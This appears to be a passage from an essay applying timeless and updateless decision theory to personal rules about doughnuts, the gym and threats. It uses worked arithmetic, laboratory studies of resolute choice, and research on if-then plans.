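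Memory and habit, then, probably explain most of his restraint. After he had walked past the shop once, he knew he could do it, and he had a rule to remember. One reader remarked that CDT would have recommended the same behaviour. That's true if, by his own standards at the time, each portion of knots was not worth eating. But if he preferred to eat them whenever he smelled them, a better comparison is another reader's, which treats two successive selves as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather both abstained than both ate, but would most like to eat while the other abstains. Neither can force the other to abstain, so any link between them beyond memory and habit gives them an additional reason to cooperate.

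### The Ten Percent Shift

*TDT for Humans* treats TDT 101 as too strong for people and offers a weaker version. Its "Ten Percent Shift" assumes that each time you make a choice, the choice becomes 10% easier. Going to the gym takes 100 units of willpower on the first day, 90 on the second, 80 on the third and so on. According to the essay, you will have used 500 units after ten days, and the habit will require no willpower from then on.

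The sum is slightly off, since 100 + 90 + 80 and so on down to 10 is 550. The assumption that effort falls in a straight line matters more. If each visit instead removes a tenth of the *remaining* effort, the effort per visit is 100, 90, 81, 72.9 and so on. It never reaches zero, and the total approaches 1,000. One reader thought the rate for her own habits was closer to 1% than 10%. The versions compare as follows if each gym visit brings benefits worth 20 units.

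| How effort falls | Effort in first 10 days | Effort on day 11 | Total effort | Benefits have repaid effort by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 10 units a day | 550 | 0 | 550 | Day 28 |
| By 10% of what remains | 651 | 35 | 1,000 | Day 50 |
| By 1 unit a day | 955 | 90 | 5,050 | Day 253 |
| By 1% of what remains | 956 | 90 | 10,000 | Day 497 |

The exact number matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to start, although the essay says it doesn't. A person who expects the gym to be effortless on day 11, and finds that it still takes a third of the original effort, may decide that she lacks willpower when she only expected the effort to fall too quickly. At the slower rates, going to the gym hardly gets easier in the first ten days.

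The shift also comes with a rule for weighing choices. You should act as if one decision brought you 10% of the benefit of making the same decision forever. One of Mowshowitz's readers had worked out that a daily doughnut at his office would put about 13 pounds on him in a year. (He assumed 250 doughnuts of 180 calories each, and 3,500 calories to the pound, which is a crude rule.) By this arithmetic:

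- a doughnut considered by itself adds 0.05 pounds
- under TDT 101, he should treat it as adding 13 pounds
- under the Ten Percent Shift, he should treat it as adding 1.3 pounds

The last figure would be about right if eating one doughnut made him ten percentage points more likely to eat one on each of the other 249 days. If it made him only one point more likely, today's doughnut would lead to about 2.5 others, and the total would be 0.18 pounds. That is more than three times what the doughnut adds by itself, but far less than 13 pounds.

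Choices don't always become easier with repetition. A reader of *TDT for Humans* noted that if something goes badly wrong the first time, you may be less willing to try again. Another did yoga every day until it became easy, then stopped because it bored him. The essay raises the opposite problem. Repetition also weakens aversions you would want to keep, so a person who makes herself tell one convenient lie may find the next one easier.

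### How often people keep to a plan

A few laboratory experiments have tested whether people stick to plans when nothing forces them to. They use gambles like Dana's because naive, sophisticated and resolute choice differ only for people whose preferences depart from expected utility.

In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007), Hey and Lotito gave 50 students at the University of York 12 decision problems. In one of them, a student had a 25% chance of getting to choose between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50, and otherwise got nothing. Before the draw, she could exchange this for a 25% chance of £31, with £1 if she lost. A student might turn down the exchange because she planned to try for the £50, and then take the £30 after all. Together, those choices would give her a 25% chance of £30 and otherwise nothing, which is plainly worse than the exchange she refused.

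The students also bid for the right to play each problem, and their bids gave some sign of what they expected to do. The naive model fitted 25 students best, the resolute model 20 and the sophisticated model 5. Only 28 students had preferences that clearly departed from expected utility. Of these, the naive model fitted 15 best, the resolute model 12 and the sophisticated model 1.

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, found many more resolute people with a simpler design. Each of 71 participants divided €40 between the two possible results of a random draw. They then divided the amount they had put on the winning result between the two results of a second draw, and kept what they had put on the winner of that draw. Everyone did this 27 times with different odds. The resolute model fitted 39 people best, the sophisticated model 16 and the naive model 9.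 The other 7 seemed to be myopic, treating the first draw as if it were the last. Of the 35 people who clearly departed from expected utility, 24 were resolute. But for about half of the participants, no model fitted significantly better than the rest.

Both research teams were surprised by how many people were resolute. Hey and Lotito suspected that their students had used the 15 minutes allowed for each set of bids to settle on a strategy.

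The results are even less settled when the odds are unknown. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues ran a modified version of the €40 design with 116 students, who had to guess the odds from boxes of flickering coloured squares. Among the half who could win real money, 36% were resolute and 57% were expected-utility maximisers, who keep to their plans without needing resolve. In the unpaid half, the figures were 24% and 67%. Hardly anyone was sophisticated. But in an investment experiment with unknown odds by Georgalos (2016), most of the participants who weren't neutral towards unknown odds were sophisticated, and only a few were resolute.

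We can't safely treat any of these percentages as the share of resolute people in the world, because they vary with the task and with the formula that the experimenters fit to the choices. The experimenters in York didn't ask anyone for a plan, because the question might have prompted people to make one. Still, a fair number of students seem to do what looked best at the start, even when nobody makes them. But they did so within a few minutes, and the only temptation was a different gamble, so people who can keep to a plan about coloured squares may still be unable to walk past a pizza shop.

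There is much more evidence on *if-then plans*, which psychologists call implementation intentions. An if-then plan specifies a cue and a response, such as "if I get to the corner by the pizza shop, then I'll cross the road", whereas "I'll eat less" states only a goal. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the cue then triggers the response, so the person doesn't have to decide again on the spot. They cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies with over 8,000 participants, in which such plans improved results by 0.65 standard deviations on average. If results follow a bell curve, the typical person with a plan did better than about 74% of the people without one.

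Across a much larger set of 642 tests, the average effects range from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on whether the plans were meant to change thoughts, feelings or behaviour. At the lower end, the typical planner does better than about 61% of people without such plans. Plans worked better when they had a strict if-then form, when people had rehearsed them, and when people badly wanted to reach the goal.

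If-then plans help people carry out a policy, which is also the focus of Holton's account of resolutions, but they don't help people work out which policy is best. They work by causing later behaviour, so a causal decision theorist can use them as readily as anyone else. Sam's plan would be "if it's not Friday and I see the tray, then I'll pick up a coffee and leave".

A person who doubts that a plan will be enough can also stake money on sticking to it. Tess preferred the cake by 6 to 5, so a forfeit worth slightly more than 1, payable to a friend on the spot, would reverse her preference. The forfeit is binding, and it works whatever she believes about her later choices. But she needs a friend who will collect the money and won't accept her excuses.

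### Excuses

The class of situations that Sam writes down is never as clear as he thinks. On a miserable Wednesday, he may think that this isn't an ordinary morning and that his rule only ever covered ordinary mornings. *TDT for Humans* calls this *conceptual gerrymandering*, after the redrawing of electoral districts to get a desired result.

Each excuse may be sincere. Suppose that over a year Sam makes exceptions for 12 colleagues' birthdays, 20 bad days, 15 days of travel and 10 days just before a holiday. Each group seems small, but together they add up to 57 doughnuts, more than the 50 or so he is supposed to have on Fridays. He should have considered all the "days on which I can think of a reason" together, because he was choosing for all of them.

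An exception is usually suspect if it occurs to him at the counter and favours the doughnut. He can write it down and let it take effect after his next review, since a good exception will still be good in three weeks. A real emergency can't wait, which is why he allowed for illness from the start.

*TDT for Humans* admits that clear boundaries reduce the problem without solving it. Its author often reads an article that makes two situations seem quite different when they had seemed alike. Sometimes the new distinction is an excuse, and sometimes it is correct. Sam can't tell which from how convinced he feels, but he can notice whether he ever finds distinctions that go against what he wants.

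### Moods that ignore the rule

People also break rules because the part of them that made the rule isn't in charge. *TDT for Humans* describes a person as something between a single program and a loose alliance of "spirits", each concerned with a need such as hunger, friendship or justice. Only one or two spirits are active at once. Its author says he has different personalities in Chinese and English. He was in a spiteful mood for a day after watching a season of *Game of Thrones* on a 13-hour flight, and when he met old school friends, he fell back into roles he had dropped years before.

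A sign of this problem is that lapses happen mostly with certain people, places or times. If Sam keeps his rule for weeks but breaks it whenever he has coffee with one colleague, his reasoning at the Sunday review probably doesn't influence what he does with her.

TDT gives no reason to count such choices as one's own output. If the hungry or spiteful Sam never consults the rule, his behaviour doesn't depend on the computation that produced the rule, and Sam should treat him more or less as he would treat somebody else. He should therefore use sophisticated choice, which means predicting what he will do in that mood and planning around it, perhaps by meeting his colleague somewhere without doughnuts. The essay suggests making the same decision ten times in a row, since by then you'll probably have made it in many states of mind. That may work for moods that come round every week, but it won't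 do much about those that, as the essay says, can lie dormant for years.

### One lapse as proof of character

Somebody who takes TDT 101 to heart may find every choice frightening, because if skipping the gym today means skipping it forever, a single missed afternoon is a disaster. A reader of *TDT for Humans* described how this can turn into a spiral, in which a person who misses the gym thinks she is someone who doesn't go, feels ashamed and discouraged, and finds it harder to go the next time. The reader thought that many people first need to learn the opposite of TDT, that one missed session is only one missed session. She suggested that it is more accurate to say today's decision makes similar decisions more likely than to say it settles them.

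How much a lapse should tell you depends on what you already know. Suppose some people keep a rule on 95% of days and the rest keep it on 50%, and Tess thinks she is equally likely to be either kind. If she eats the cake on the first day, the probability that she is the reliable kind falls to 9%. If she keeps the rule for ten days and lapses on the eleventh, that probability is still 98%. Even a reliable person has a 79% chance of at least one lapse in a month, so anyone who takes the first lapse as proof that the rule has failed will abandon most of the rules she could have kept.

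A lapse on the first day is worse news, but it is evidence only about how well Tess keeps this particular rule as things now stand. She can change the rule, the cue, or her way home. She shouldn't treat the 9% as a decision that some deeper self has already made, because if she gives up for that reason, her expectation of failure will have caused it.

It helps if the policy covers lapses. Mowshowitz had decided in advance what he would do if the scales showed him above his baseline, so a bad week led to stricter meals and not to an argument with himself about whether he was the sort of person who could lose weight. Tess might decide that after any lapse she'll follow the rule the next day, without trying to make up for it.

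### Assuming that others reason alike

A person who has had some success treating her present choice as settling her later ones may start to apply the same reasoning to other people. Suppose Uma shares a kitchen with five others. She washes everybody's dishes because she reasons that flatmates who think as she does will decide the same way. A month later, she has done nearly all the washing-up. Her flatmates had never thought about it in those terms, so they didn't share the reasoning that would have linked their decisions to hers.

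Uma remembers her own resolutions and has the same temperament from one day to the next, but her flatmates share neither her memory nor her temperament. So *s* may be high between Uma on Monday and Uma on Tuesday but close to zero between her and the man across the corridor, well below the 43% needed in the one-off prisoner's dilemma considered earlier. *Application of functional updateless timeless decision theory to everyday life* quotes Dai, who is puzzled that people in his circle don't question this kind of coordination between humans more. It seems to him a weirder idea than the danger from AI, with weaker arguments behind it, yet it meets with less scepticism.

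The sign to look for is that Uma keeps cooperating whatever the others do, and blames bad luck when they don't cooperate. A rota will do far more than a theory to get them to wash up.

### Refusing every threat

The most expensive mistake is to conclude from the retro blackmail problem that one must never give in to a threat, whatever it costs. Kate's calculation about her locked files works for any threat. Let *s* again be the probability that the person making it would have left her alone if she were someone who refuses. If *P* is the payment demanded and *L* is the loss if she refuses, refusing is the better policy only when

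*s* > 1 − *P*/*L*

| Threat | Payment | Loss if refused | *s* must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate's locked files | $20,000 | $50,000 | 60% |
| The same files, if losing them would ruin her | $20,000 | $500,000 | 96% |
| An armed robber who wants her purse | $100 | $1,000,000 | 99.99% |

The larger the threatened loss *L* is relative to the demand, the surer Kate has to be, before refusing, that the threat was aimed at people who give in. No street robber predicts his victims nearly that accurately, so even by the updateless calculation Kate should hand over her purse. A rule of refusing "at any cost" leaves *L* out of the calculation.

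There may be better reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with prediction. If Kate pays the man who locked her files, he may demand money again. Suppose that each victim who pays faces one further demand of the same size, on average, and pays that too. A policy of paying then costs her $40,000, and refusing is better if *s* is above 20%. Her estimate of *s* is exactly 20%, so she should be indifferent. The second demand would be an effect of her paying the first, so a CDT agent would count it too.

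Refusing to pay doesn't commit Kate to revenge, either. Revenge is a different policy, which has its own drawbacks whenever the prospect of it fails to deter someone, and it may well be a crime. She would need separate reasons to think that people who might threaten her can foresee it and would be deterred.

Kate's rule about threats shows signs of failing if she can't name any loss that would make her give in, has never asked how the other person chooses his victims, or has begun to see ordinary demands as blackmail. For example, she might see a landlord's request for overdue rent as blackmail, even though he would ask any tenant for it and did not predict how she would respond.

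As with doughnuts, Kate should settle the policy before she needs it. She can list the kinds of threat she might face, put a rough figure on *P*, *L* and *s* for each, and decide whom she would call. This may also show her that *L* is the easiest of the three to change. If she keeps copies of her files somewhere the criminal can't reach, refusing him might cost her $5,000 instead of $50,000. That is less than the $20,000 he wants, so she can refuse without wondering whether he predicted her.
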